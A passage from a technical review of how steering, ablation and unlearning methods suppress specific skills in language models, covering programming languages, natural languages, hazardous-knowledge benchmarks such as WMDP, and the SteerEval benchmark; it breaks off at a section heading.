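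If every language has its own component, some neurons might serve only one language. In *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for such neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and CodeLlama 7B. They measured how often each neuron was active on English and on 11 programming languages, and selected the neurons that were active mainly on one or two languages. They then switched off a language's neurons and measured how much worse the model predicted each language.

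In Llama 3.1 8B, switching off a programming language's neurons mainly harmed that language in most cases, including Python. The effect was much less selective for Java and C#, whose programs also had internal representations most like those of equivalent programs in other languages. How easily an operator could remove one language may therefore depend on how many others closely resemble it.

In CodeLlama 7B, which had far more specialised training on code, only the neurons selective for English had a sizeable effect. Switching off more than 12,500 neurons for a programming language sometimes damaged other languages more than it damaged the target language. Kargaran and colleagues suggest that training mostly on code leads languages to share more neurons, although a comparison of two models can't establish this.

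Neurons exclusive to one language were mostly in the last three layers, where a model selects its next token. In the middle layers, different languages mixed. For example, when CodeLlama translated a loop from Java to Rust, its intermediate activations decoded to words such as "range" and "until", which are not keywords in either language. This suggests that the model represents the idea of a range in a form that many languages share, then converts it to Rust syntax in the late layers. Switching off the late neurons for a language might therefore stop the model from writing in that language but preserve its understanding of what the program should do.

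### A property of code that crosses languages

An operator might want to suppress one use or property of code rather than one language. In *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026) studied code security using pairs of programs, one with a vulnerability and the other with it fixed. They made separate difference-in-means vectors for Python, C/C++ and Java.

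The vectors were similar across languages. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine was 0.85 between Python and C/C++, 0.73 between C/C++ and Java, and 0.58 between Python and Java. In three models specialised for programming, all cosines were between 0.84 and 0.95.

The prompts' shared format, a question with two programs as possible answers, can't explain why the security vectors were so close to each other. A vector for whether Python code works correctly, made in the same way, had a cosine of only 0.02 with the Python security vector in Llama 3.1 8B. In the programming models, the security and correctness vectors overlapped more, with cosines of 0.19 to 0.44, so steering on one property would be more likely to affect the other.

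Wendlinger and colleagues used only the Python vector in their later steering experiments, including those on C and C++. When Llama 3.1 8B chose between two programs, steering it towards the insecure one changed more answers than steering it towards the secure one, so insecure code was harder to suppress than to induce.

The models also represented narrower concepts within security. Activations for different kinds of vulnerability, such as memory errors and unchecked input, formed partly separate clusters, most clearly in layers 20 to 25. Some of this separation may reflect differences in programming language, since memory errors occur mainly in languages such as C.

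### What a narrower suppression would have to separate

These experiments suggest that models have a general programming capability, with knowledge of individual languages built on top, although the boundary is blurred and varies between models. To suppress only Python, an operator would need to remove the model's tendency to choose it, and perhaps also knowledge specific to it, such as its syntax and libraries. The operator would also have to preserve the model's ability to work out what a program should do, because writing code in any other language requires that too. Steering can change which language the model chooses, but removing knowledge of one language without damaging the others is harder. The selective neurons in Llama 3.1 8B are the best sign so far that it may be possible.

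The rule for finding a coding region suggests a stricter test. Instead of protecting weights that matter for Wikipedia, an experimenter could protect those that matter for other programming languages:

R_Python = top_k(I_Python) \ top_k(I_other languages)

If zeroing this region stopped the model from completing and understanding Python without impairing its Java, Python would be separable in practice. The neuron results suggest that this would work better for Python than for Java or C#, and better in a general model than in one trained mainly on code. Even then, a user could ask for the program in Java and translate it into Python with another tool.

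Suppressing one use of code, such as writing programs that attack other computers, requires a different contrast. The use can occur in any language, so the examples should compare code written for that purpose with other code in the same languages. The language and general programming components would then mostly cancel, as they did in the security vectors, and what remains might represent a program's purpose more than the skill of writing it. Steering against that component could make a model less likely to write an attack when the purpose is obvious. But a user could divide the same program into ordinary-looking functions, which the model could write using only the general skill that the operator had chosen to keep.

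## Suppressing one natural language

Natural languages are probably the best case for suppressing one skill without harming similar ones. Nearly every word of a Portuguese sentence marks it as Portuguese, whereas many tokens in a Python program could also appear in Java. Experimenters can also use parallel text, the same sentences translated into many languages, to vary the language while keeping the content fixed. The narrow concept here is a single language, and the broader one is a family such as the Romance languages, which include Portuguese, Spanish, French and Italian.

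"Suppressing French" could mean stopping a model from answering in French (expression) or stopping it from understanding French (ability). Most experiments measure either the language of the answer or how well the model predicts text in a language. The second measure mixes expression and ability.

### Ablating the features of one language

In *LangFIR*, Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026) found language-specific SAE latents using text in only one language. They ran 100 sentences in that language through Llama 3.1 8B and kept the latents that were active in every sentence. Most of these respond to things found in any text, such as punctuation and spaces. To filter them out, they also ran 100 sequences of random tokens and discarded every latent that was active in all of them. This usually left fewer than five latents per language. Steering vectors built without the filter produced the intended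 language about 18 times less often.

They then ablated the directions of the target language's two strongest latents at each layer and measured prediction loss on new sentences in English, Portuguese, German, Polish and Chinese. Ablating the Portuguese, German, Polish or Chinese latents substantially raised the loss on that language and hardly changed it on the others. The effect was generally larger in later layers, though less so for Chinese. Ablating the English latents had almost no effect, even on English.

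This is more selective than any result for Python. Directional ablation acts on all text, so activations for the other languages must have only a small component along the Portuguese direction. However, the test was lenient because Portuguese was the only Romance language and Polish the only Slavic one. Random tokens filter out latents common to all text, but not a latent that Portuguese shares with Spanish, so a latent for Romance languages in general could look specific to Portuguese.

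### Steering from one language to another

Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, computed a direction, called the language axis, for each pair of languages from at least 10,000 translated sentence pairs. Srivastav recorded the activation at the last token of each sentence, subtracted the overall average, and used principal component analysis to find the 150 directions along which the activations varied most. The language axis is the one of these directions that best separates the two languages relative to their spread. A steering strength of 1 moves an activation by the average distance between the languages along this axis.

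In Qwen 3.5-2B, steering from Chinese towards English at layer 18 of 24 with a strength of 2 cut the share of Chinese characters in the output from 0.890 to 0.003. At a strength of 5, steering along the language axis reduced it to 0.001, while a random vector of the same size left it at 0.866.

Ablation was much less effective. Removing the axis at an early or middle layer left the share of Chinese characters close to 0.890. The share fell sharply, to 0.176, only when the axis was removed at the last layer. Later layers can probably restore the language from other information in the residual stream. This form of ablation also moves an activation only to the average of the two languages, whereas steering can push it to the English side.

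The best layers varied with the model, the language pair and the direction of steering. In Qwen 3.5-2B, steering into Chinese worked best at layers 17 to 23, while steering into English worked over a wider range. Strong steering in roughly the last quarter of a model's layers tended to make the output repetitive.

English was the hardest language to suppress and, like Python and NumPy, is the model's default. In Qwen 3.5-9B, 82.5% of outputs steered from Chinese to English reached the intended language without heavy repetition, compared with 6.6% in the other direction. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 36.5% and 13.7%. Between Chinese and Spanish, neither direction was consistently easier. *Language Arithmetics* (Gurgurov, Trinley et al., 2025) found only 61 neurons specific to English in Llama 3.1 8B, against 269 to 1,492 for each of 20 other languages. Wong and colleagues suggest that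 English is entangled with general concepts in these models, which would also explain why ablating their English latents had so little effect.

Even successful steering sometimes changed the content of an answer. Among 18 of the best outputs steered from Chinese to English in Qwen 3.5-2B, 13 preserved the facts of the unsteered answer and two contradicted it. Srivastav also steered the model towards Chinese on 200 easy science questions:

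| Condition | Reasoning in Chinese | Valid answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0% | 100% | 92% |
| Instruction to use Chinese | 70.5% | 99% | 85.5% |
| Moderate steering | 98% | 87% | 80.5% |
| Strong steering | 100% | 0% | 0% |

With moderate steering, most of the loss came from badly formatted answers. Of the 174 valid ones, 92.5% were correct.

Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *ReCoVeR the Target Language*, tried to isolate language from content more directly, and evaluated their method on 18 languages. At each layer, they averaged the activations for the same set of sentences in each language. They then averaged these language averages to get a content vector, and subtracted it from each of them:

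r_French = v_French − average of v over all languages

The steering vector used to make a model answer a French prompt in German was a scaled version of r_German − r_French, added at every layer. The subtraction cancels the content vector, leaving a difference in means between German and French versions of the same text.

They tested Llama 3.1 8B on prompts that asked for an answer in a different language from the question. Steering raised the share of lines in the requested language from 33.1% to 93.7%. Accuracy rose only from 16.6% to 25.4%, even though an answer in the wrong language counted as incorrect. Many of the answers that steering switched to the requested language must therefore have been wrong, but the scores don't show whether steering caused those errors.

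The evidence that steering preserves task performance is stronger when the question and answer are in the same language. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in German, Spanish, Indonesian, Swahili and Chinese, steering changed Llama's accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points. On open questions, steering lowered its accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%, while an earlier steering method lowered it to 52.8%. These tests steered the model towards a language rather than away from one, so they provide little evidence of how suppressing a language affects performance.

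### Damage to related languages

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten languages, some of them closely related. For each language, they ranked SAE latents by how much more active each was on that language than on the others, and ablated the top two. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating the French latents raised the loss most on French and hardly at all on Japanese, but at some layers it also raised the loss on Spanish considerably. At six layers, the second French latent was also one of the top two for Spanish, so ablating it removed something that both languages use.

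Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, measured the effect on written answers. They switched off neurons that were active mainly on one or two languages, much as Kargaran and colleagues later did for programming languages. They then asked Llama 2 70B open-ended questions in several languages, and GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 10:

| Neurons switched off | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Chinese | Japanese |
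|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.19 | 3.51 | 3.70 | 4.30 | 2.86 |
| Random | 4.22 | 3.35 | 3.53 | 4.18 | 2.99 |
| French | 2.50 | 2.29 | 3.01 | 3.69 | 2.76 |
| Spanish | 2.57 | 2.01 | 3.14 | 3.51 | 2.56 |
| Vietnamese | 3.19 | 2.49 | 2.74 | 3.93 | 2.74 |
| Chinese | 3.56 | 2.96 | 3.64 | 2.46 | 2.31 |
| Japanese | 3.69 | 3.07 | 3.49 | 3.21 | 1.84 |

Switching off the Spanish neurons lowered the French score by 1.62, almost as much as switching off the French neurons did (1.69). Common ancestry can't explain all such effects across languages, because switching off the Vietnamese neurons lowered the Spanish score slightly more than the Vietnamese score, and the two languages are unrelated. Chinese and Japanese are also unrelated, but about a quarter of their neurons overlapped, which Tang and colleagues attribute to shared characters.

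Writing systems seem to matter. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) reports an experiment on neurons in Llama 3 8B that were specific to Hindi in its native script. Replacing their activations with averages from another language multiplied perplexity on Hindi by 7.74. Doing the same to neurons that also responded to Hindi in Latin letters had only a modest effect. An intervention against Hindi might therefore leave romanised Hindi largely intact. But script isn't the only factor. Hindi and Urdu use different scripts, yet their vectors were one of the closest pairs among the 19 languages in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026).

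A language's steering vector also contains features shared across its language family. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) reports that vectors within the Romance or Germanic family were highly similar, even though each was made by contrasting one language with all the others. This is because subtracting an average over many languages removes only part of what a family shares. Suppose four of 18 languages are Romance and each contains the same Romance component, r. The average over all 18 then contains only 4/18 of r, so subtracting it leaves 78% of r in the Portuguese vector. Steering against Portuguese with this vector would also push against Spanish. Contrasting Portuguese with Spanish alone would cancel r, just as contrasting Python with other programming languages cancels what they share.

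No study seems to have compared suppressing a whole language family with suppressing one of its members. In the closest experiment, Gurgurov and colleagues put 70 English questions to Llama 3.1 8B and switched off the neurons for one language after another. With English off, the model sometimes answered in Spanish, French or Russian. With French off too, it mostly switched to Russian. Once Spanish, Italian and Portuguese were also off, it answered more often in Russian, Arabic and Chinese. Some English, Spanish and French answers persisted throughout. Gurgurov and colleagues recorded only the language of the answers, so they could not tell how much ability the model kept in the suppressed languages or lost in the others.

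A language family may still be easier to suppress cleanly than one of its languages, because the scoring favours the broader target, as it does for coding over Python. Gurgurov and colleagues report that Swedish and Danish shared 290 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, about 75% of each language's total.

### Answering in a language and understanding it

Steering can change the language of a model's answer while leaving it able to understand the original language. When Srivastav steered Qwen away from English, it still understood the science questions in English and reasoned about them correctly in Chinese. Tang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they deleted neurons instead of steering. Without its Simplified Chinese neurons, Llama 2 still understood a Simplified Chinese question about climbing Everest, but answered in a mixture of Traditional Chinese and English.

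Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Less Language is More*, tested comprehension in 11 languages. They split the average activations for each language into a component common to all the languages and a subspace in which the languages differ. The more of this subspace they removed, the more Qwen 2.5 7B answered in English, whatever the language of the prompt. In their main experiment, they removed it at middle layers and restored it at higher layers, which kept the answers mostly in their usual languages. Average accuracy on mathematics problems then rose by 0.5 to 3.5 points in all ten models tested.

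The models evidently did not need the removed information to solve problems in those languages. But the experimenters mainly edited activations at the last token of the prompt. The models could still read the unedited activations for the rest of the question, so the result does not show that they could understand a language if all trace of it were removed.

*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) offers an explanation for why a model's content can be separate from its output language. The researchers decoded the intermediate activations of four models into words as the models wrote in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin. In Llama 3.1 70B, the English equivalent appeared in the decoded activations for about 55% of the words it wrote, especially nouns and verbs. Some of these words have the same spelling in both languages, which inflates the figure. Steering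 vectors for a topic, such as animals, also worked better when computed from English text, even if the output was in another language. If a model often represents content in a form close to English and converts it to French later, late-layer steering can change the French wording without removing the content.

Interventions that affect comprehension are harder to keep selective. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) distinguishes neurons that move an input language into a shared internal representation from neurons that move the result into the output language. It reports that switching off 1,000 of the input neurons made Llama 3 8B produce gibberish. Switching off 1,000 of the output neurons often did too, but sometimes the model gave a coherent, relevant answer in another language.

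Wong and Deng found that prediction loss rose, but this does not show which ability the model lost. A model that assigns most of its probability to English words will predict French text badly even if it can understand every sentence. To measure comprehension separately, an experimenter could ablate the French latents and ask the model in English what a French passage means.

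## Suppressing hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity knowledge

Dangerous knowledge is hard to tell apart from the harmless knowledge around it, whereas nearly every word of a sentence reveals its language. Vaccine developers and bioweapon developers need many of the same facts about viruses, and security teams study attacks to stop them. An operator who wants to withhold dangerous knowledge, from everyone or only from some users, therefore has to suppress a narrow part of a broad and useful field.

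### The WMDP benchmark

The usual test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security that Li and colleagues released in 2024. Experimenters try to lower a model's score to about 25%, which it would get by guessing, while preserving its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The experiments below cover biology and cybersecurity but not chemistry.

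Raw scores can make a suppression method look weaker than it is. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, scores 43.10% on the cybersecurity questions, which is 18.1 points above chance. A method that lowers the score by nine points has therefore removed about half of the knowledge the test can detect.

A model that scores near 25%, the chance level, may be unable to retrieve the answers, or it may be misreading the questions or picking the same letter every time. MMLU has the same format, so a good MMLU score shows that the model can still answer multiple-choice questions on other topics. Even a chance-level score does not mean the knowledge is gone, because users can often recover knowledge that a method has suppressed.

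Li and colleagues also proposed a suppression method, representation misdirection (RMU), which later researchers use as a standard comparison. It retrains the model instead of steering it. Training minimises

‖h_hazard − cu‖² + β‖h_ordinary − h_original‖²

Here h_hazard is the model's activation on hazardous text, u is a random direction chosen once, and c sets how far to push. The second term keeps activations on ordinary text close to what they were before training, and β sets that term's weight. RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's cybersecurity score from 43.10 to 28.20 and its MMLU score from 58.90 to 57.50.

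### Steering with and without a gate

In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) got a slightly better result than RMU without changing any weights. Their method has a preparation stage and a stage that runs with each question.

To prepare, they pass the hazardous texts through a sentence encoder, a small separate network that gives texts on the same topic similar vectors, and group the texts into clusters. They then run the main model on each cluster and average its activations at one layer to get one vector per cluster. They also compute the average activation, r, for texts whose content the model should keep.

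When a question arrives, the sentence encoder compares it with the centre of each cluster. If no cosine reaches a threshold, 0.55 in their main experiments, the model runs unchanged. This is the gate. If one or more clusters match, the method averages their vectors and ablates the direction of r from the result, which leaves a vector v. It then rescales v to the typical length of an activation, subtracts a fraction α of it, and restores the activation's original length:

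h ← ‖h‖ (h − αv) / ‖h − αv‖

This rotates h without changing its length. If v is at right angles to h and equally long, α = 0.2 turns h by about 11 degrees.

On Zephyr-7B, this lowered the cybersecurity score from 43.10 to 26.47, removing 92% of the margin above chance. MMLU fell only from 58.90 to 58.05.

The concept vector in *Beyond Forgetting* came from the weights of a linear classifier trained to separate two sets of prompts by their activations. When the same model was steered with this vector and no gate, any strength that lowered the WMDP score also lowered the MMLU score.

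This result is weaker evidence against steering than it seems. The researchers checked the steering with TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, so the steered concept was evidently truthfulness. There is no reason to expect a truthfulness vector to affect questions about computer viruses more than questions about history.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ungated steering more fairly in *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, because they used a direction related to the topic. They steered Gemma 2 2B against a single SAE latent that represents terms about cyber threats. At a strength of −200, the cybersecurity score fell from 37.59 to 29.94, but MMLU fell from 56.83 to 35.79, and scores on TruthfulQA and school mathematics fell to zero. The model lost about 61% of its margin above chance on the cybersecurity questions and 66%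 on MMLU, so the steering did not selectively suppress cybersecurity knowledge.

### Whether the gate, the direction or the layer explains the difference

*Beyond Forgetting* also includes a version that uses the same kind of truthfulness vector but confines it to hazardous text. The researchers trained the model as in RMU, with the truthfulness vector in place of the random direction. Because training penalises any change on ordinary text, it builds something like a gate into the weights. Together with the other experiments, this covers all four combinations of direction and scope:

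| Direction | Applied to all inputs | Confined to hazardous inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Related to the topic | One SAE latent: WMDP 37.59 → 29.94, MMLU 56.83 → 35.79 | Gated redirection: WMDP 43.10 → 26.47, MMLU 58.90 → 58.05 |
| Unrelated to the topic | Truthfulness steering: both unchanged or both lower | Training towards truthfulness: WMDP 54.4 → 28.2, MMLU 58.4 → 54.9 |

Of the four methods, only the two confined to hazardous inputs succeeded; the other two applied to all inputs. This suggests that the choice of inputs matters more than the direction of the intervention. The comparison is rough, because the SAE experiment used a different model, the truthfulness scores are averaged over biology and cybersecurity, and training is not the same as a gate.

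Turani and colleagues tested the gate on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model must forget some of the 200 fictional authors it has learned about. They removed the gate and the clusters together and steered every input with a single vector. In Llama 3.2 1B, a utility score covering the other authors and general facts fell from 0.60 to zero. In Llama 3.2 3B, it fell from 0.67 to 0.52 when the model had to forget 1% of the authors, and from 0.66 to 0.54 when it had to forget 5%.

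That test can't separate the effect of the gate from that of the clusters, but another test can. The researchers kept the clusters and lowered the gate's threshold to 0.3 or less, so the gate opened for many unrelated questions. Utility and fluency then fell as steering got stronger. With a threshold of 0.5 or more, both held up across the full range of strengths.

The exact direction mattered much less. On TOFU, Turani and colleagues replaced their vector with a difference in means and found almost the same forgetting and utility. Removing the part along r mainly kept the text fluent at high strengths. In *Beyond Forgetting*, training towards a random vector worked slightly better than training towards truthfulness, scoring 25.6 on WMDP and 55.9 on MMLU. But the random vector had to stay the same throughout training. When the researchers drew a new one at every step, the pushes cancelled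 out and the WMDP score stayed at 53.1.

The choice of direction matters for ablation. Training the model to remove a random direction from its activations on hazardous text left the WMDP score at 50.2, because activations have almost no component along a random direction. Removing the truthfulness direction lowered the WMDP score to 32.9 but also lowered the MMLU score to 52.0.

The choice of layer is unlikely to explain why the MMLU score was preserved. With the gate in place, utility on TOFU was 0.60 at every layer and strength that Turani and colleagues tried in the 1B model, but the layer affected how much the model forgot and how fluent it remained. They report that the choice of layer mattered more on WMDP than on TOFU and attribute this to WMDP testing higher-level reasoning, but they give no WMDP scores for individual layers.

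Other evidence on layers is mixed. Wang, Li and colleagues steered against SAE latents at six layers of a 26-layer Gemma model and found that layer 3 lowered the cybersecurity score most. They chose the layer by that score alone, so it may just be where steering did the most damage overall. In *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small added modules and measured both forgetting and retention on TOFU. Middle layers did best, while changing early layers damaged knowledge the model should have kept and changing late layers produced little forgetting.

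### What the gate leaves unanswered

A gate turns much of the problem into recognising a topic. When the gate is open, any sufficiently destructive intervention would lower the WMDP score to 25%, whatever its direction. MMLU scores would not show the damage as long as the gate stayed closed for MMLU questions. Turani and colleagues' WMDP results do not include a random vector with the same gate, so the low score doesn't establish that hazardous cybersecurity knowledge has a direction of its own.

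On TOFU, they did test replacing the rotation behind the gate with an instruction to refuse the question. The instruction scored only 0.13 on forgetting, where higher is better, compared with 0.68 for the rotation. It can stop the model from answering, but the score depends on the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, which the instruction barely changed.

The gate is also fairly crude. The researchers set its threshold to separate the material to be forgotten from general web text, and keyword matching worked as well as the sentence encoder. In one test, the gate opened for 86% of questions about the authors to be forgotten and 1% of unrelated questions. Questions about attacking a server and questions about defending it share most of their vocabulary, so such a gate could easily open for both.

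Breadth therefore affects gated steering differently from ordinary steering. A whole field such as cybersecurity is easy to recognise by its vocabulary, and if its parts have different directions, the operator can store more vectors. Recognising only the dangerous questions within the field is harder. Turani and colleagues suggest using a stronger or more specialised encoder when the material to forget overlaps more with the material to keep.

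### Using SAE latents to guide retraining

Wang, Li and colleagues' main method uses SAE latents to guide retraining, and it did far less damage to the model than steering against one latent. They first measured how active each latent was on cybersecurity text and on Wikipedia articles. They then used the latents most characteristic of cybersecurity to define a "relevant" subspace, and those least active on cybersecurity text to define an "irrelevant" one.

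Training then had three aims:

- Push activations on cybersecurity text towards a random vector inside the irrelevant subspace.
- Keep activations on Wikipedia text close to their original values.
- Limit weight changes that fall outside the relevant subspace.

The first two aims are the same as in RMU, except that RMU's random vector can point anywhere. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B, in percent:

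| Method | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | TruthfulQA | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.59 | 56.83 | 49.20 | 43.75 |
| Steering, one latent, −200 | 29.94 | 35.79 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Steering, one latent, −500 | 27.13 | 25.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| RMU | 27.13 | 56.00 | 47.12 | 39.80 |
| SAE-guided projection | 23.91 | 55.55 | 48.47 | 42.08 |

Steering at −500 and RMU reached the same cybersecurity score, but steering also reduced the model's MMLU score to about chance. SAE-guided projection's lower score (23.91, against 27.13 for RMU) is weak evidence that less knowledge remains, because both scores are so close to chance. Its advantage is clearer in mathematics, where it preserved 2.3 points more than RMU.

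SAE-guided projection used 1,024 latents, which makes it less likely to miss text where a specific latent fires instead of a general one. But Gemma 2 2B's residual stream has only 2,304 dimensions, so a subspace built from 1,024 directions could cover up to 44% of them. The researchers used far more than a single vector even for one hazardous domain, though they may not have needed to.

### What happens as the set to be forgotten grows

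Suppressing a whole field requires averaging over more varied material than suppressing a single topic. In *Unlearning Under Imbalance*, Orsingher, De Min and colleagues (2026) argue that this limits steering. They studied how to make models that process both images and text forget facts about particular people. As the number of people to be forgotten grows, the average activation for those people approaches the average over everyone, so subtracting one from the other leaves almost nothing. They offer this argument as a reason for designing a different method, not as an experimental result.

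A simple model reproduces the argument. Suppose the activation for topic i is m + dᵢ, where m is the average over everything and the dᵢ are orthogonal unit vectors. The average over n topics then differs from m by a vector of length 1/√n, which is 0.10 for 100 topics. Scaling this vector back up doesn't help much, because its cosine with each topic's own direction dᵢ is also only 0.10.

The outcome changes if the topics have something in common. Suppose each dᵢ is a shared vector s plus a separate component eᵢ, all at right angles and of length 1. The average then approaches s as topics are added:

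| Number of topics | Cosine with each topic, nothing shared | Cosine with each topic, shared component |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.71 |

A broad field can therefore have a useful steering vector if its parts share a component that the contrasting texts lack. Orsingher and colleagues had to contrast some people with others, which cancelled out whatever people have in common. Contrasting cybersecurity text with general text should preserve what cybersecurity topics share.

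Contrasting dangerous cybersecurity with harmless cybersecurity cancels most of what the two share, just as contrasting Python with other languages cancels what programming languages share. This leaves whatever distinguishes the dangerous topics as a group. If techniques for stealing passwords and corrupting memory have little in common beyond belonging to cybersecurity, their average will represent neither well. The argument about growing sets may therefore apply more strongly to a narrow but varied set of hazards than to the whole field that contains them.

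Orsingher and colleagues also provide evidence that a shared component survives averaging. They studied cases where most of the people to be forgotten belonged to one group, such as men with right-wing politics. They reasoned that the average would then represent the group, so they used it to decide which components to remove from their vectors. They measured bias by how far the model's predictions about new people depended on traits such as gender. The correction lowered the bias score after unlearning from 23.32 to 0.16. It also weakened forgetting slightly, with accuracy on the forgotten facts rising from 31.44% to 34.83%.

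Two designs use several vectors instead of a single average. Orsingher and colleagues compute one vector per person and use these vectors during training. Turani and colleagues compute one vector per cluster. On TOFU, they used two clusters for two authors and ten clusters for ten authors.

The experiment without clusters or a gate is a small test of the argument. In Llama 3.2 3B, a single vector achieved a forgetting score of 0.49 for two authors and 0.50 for ten, up from 0.02 and 0.04 with no steering. If the vector had lost its content as the number of authors grew, the score should have fallen. But ten authors is a small set, and a vector that disturbs the model generally could produce the same pattern. Utility on other questions dropped, which suggests that some of the forgetting came from general disturbance.

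### Damage to neighbouring subjects

A model's overall MMLU score can fall only slightly even when its scores in the subjects closest to the target fall severely. MMLU covers 57 subjects, and only a few are close to cybersecurity. If a model's computer security score fell from 70% to 25% and nothing else changed, an average that weights every subject equally would fall by 45/57, or 0.8 points. Gated redirection lowered the average by 0.85 points, which could reflect a total loss of computer security knowledge or a slight loss across many subjects.

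Wang, Liu and colleagues come closer to measuring local damage, because they describe their MMLU average as focusing on topics similar to biosecurity and cybersecurity. They compared RMU with their own method, null-space projection, on several models. These are two of them, in percent:

| Model and method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 64.5 | 44.5 | 60.8 |
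| Zephyr-7B, null-space projection | 37.0 | 33.8 | 48.7 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 40.9 | 30.4 | 42.4 |
| Yi-34B, original | 75.3 | 49.7 | 72.6 |
| Yi-34B, null-space projection | 45.2 | 27.4 | 71.0 |
| Yi-34B, RMU | 51.2 | 29.0 | 70.6 |

In Zephyr-7B, RMU lowered this average by 18 points, compared with the 1.4 points that Li and colleagues found on MMLU. Some of the gap probably reflects damage to neighbouring subjects. The choice of subjects can't explain all of it, because RMU also suppressed cybersecurity less in this experiment than in theirs, so the settings or implementation probably differed. The average also combines several subjects, so scores in college biology and computer security could have fallen by very different amounts.

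The damage was much smaller in Yi-34B, where null-space projection lowered the biology score by 30 points and the MMLU average by only 1.6. Larger models may represent hazardous and harmless knowledge more separately, but a comparison of two models from different families isn't enough to establish that.

Null-space projection also shows why a narrow target inside a useful field is difficult. Wang, Liu and colleagues add a small module to several layers and allow it to change activations only along directions that the text to be kept hardly uses. If H_keep is the matrix of activations on that text, they look for a change E such that

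E · H_keep ≈ 0

Within that limit, they push activations on hazardous text in directions that make the original answers less likely. But if the hazardous text uses only directions that the protected text also uses, no allowed change can affect it. Protecting more of the surrounding field therefore leaves fewer directions for suppressing the hazardous part.

This makes the choice of protected text important. In their WMDP experiment, Wang, Liu and colleagues name only Wikipedia articles as the text to keep, and the trained methods in *Beyond Forgetting* and the SAE study also protect Wikipedia text. Such a broad sample contains little about virology or network security, so training does little to preserve knowledge of these subjects. Kum and colleagues' coding experiment had a similar weakness, since they protected weights important for Wikipedia text, and performance in mathematics fell.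 Wang, Liu and colleagues describe adding harmless academic texts in their general approach, which should protect neighbouring subjects better but limit how far the hazardous knowledge can be suppressed.

None of these studies compares suppressing a whole field with suppressing one part of it. Comparing biology with cybersecurity can't replace that test, because neither field contains the other, and which one was easier to suppress depended on the method. In Zephyr-7B, null-space projection removed 70% of the margin above chance in biology and 55% in cybersecurity, while RMU removed 60% in biology and 72% in cybersecurity.

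A direct test of the effect of breadth would use the same model and steering method to suppress all of biology, and then only dangerous virology. The steering vector for dangerous virology would need to contrast it with harmless biology, and the experimenters would need to report scores for college biology, medicine and ordinary virology separately. They would also need to score both suppressions on the same dangerous questions, because the scoring would otherwise favour the broader target.

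## Steering behaviours described at different levels of detail

An operator who finds a model too deferential could describe the change they want broadly, as "be less deferential", or exactly, as "never write 'as you wish'". Two benchmarks from 2026 systematically vary this level of detail. Both mostly test whether steering can induce a behaviour, so they provide only indirect evidence about suppression.

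### One target at three levels

SteerEval, which Xu and colleagues released in March 2026, has eight targets at each of three levels of detail in three domains: personality, sentiment and language features. In the general version of one group of targets, the model should express autonomy rather than dependency. In a more detailed version, it should do so through self-directed choice, presenting decisions as its own instead of deferring to others. In the most exact version, it must use the word "self-authored".

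Each target came with 70 training questions, each with one answer that matched the target and one that didn't. The researchers worded the two answers as similarly as possible so that the difference between them would isolate the target. They steered at one layer per model, used five more questions to choose a coefficient for each target, and tested it on another 30. GPT-4.1 mini gave each reply three scores from 0 to 4, for the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is their harmonic mean.

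These are the averages for Gemma-2-9B. They include a fourth domain, reasoning patterns, which covers habits such as drawing conclusions only from stated premises.

| Method | General intent | Manner | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.15 | 1.12 | 0.05 |
| Difference in means | 2.76 | 2.55 | 0.07 |
| Trained vector | 2.94 | 2.52 | 1.72 |
| Written instruction | 2.99 | 3.29 | 3.14 |

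Xu and colleagues conclude that control often degrades as targets become more detailed. With difference in means, though, performance dropped sharply only when the target was a particular word or phrase. Specifying the manner lowered performance very little, and in Llama 3.1 8B the vectors did slightly better on manner (2.44) than on general intent (2.38).

At the word level, steering with a difference in means barely changed the model's output, possibly because the search usually chose a weak coefficient. It settled on 1, the lowest value in the published settings, for 25 of the 32 word-level targets but only one of the 32 general targets. Probably no coefficient produced the required word on the five validation questions, so every setting scored about zero and the scores gave no basis for choosing a stronger one. Stronger steering doesn't seem to solve the problem, since Xu and colleagues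 report that the concept score often stayed low even when the steering was strong enough to damage the rest of the reply.

Adding the same vector at every token is poorly suited to making a model use a specific word, such as "self-authored", once, at a point where it makes sense. A vector strong enough to produce the word in a sentence where it doesn't fit may also produce it again in the next sentence.

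A single trained vector can sometimes steer a model to use exact wording. Wu, Yu and colleagues' method, which optimises the vector to make matching answers more likely than non-matching ones, scored 1.72 on exact wording in Gemma but only about 0.8 to 0.9 in the other two models. The written instruction had an advantage because it contained the required word, so the model only had to copy it.

SteerEval can't separate the effect of a target's exactness from the effect of its rarity. Its word-level targets were meant to prove that a strategy was in use, so the researchers asked for requirements that rarely appear without an explicit instruction. Unsteered Gemma scored 1.15 on the general targets but close to zero on the exact ones. A common word might have been much easier to induce than "self-authored".

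### Formats, manners and personas

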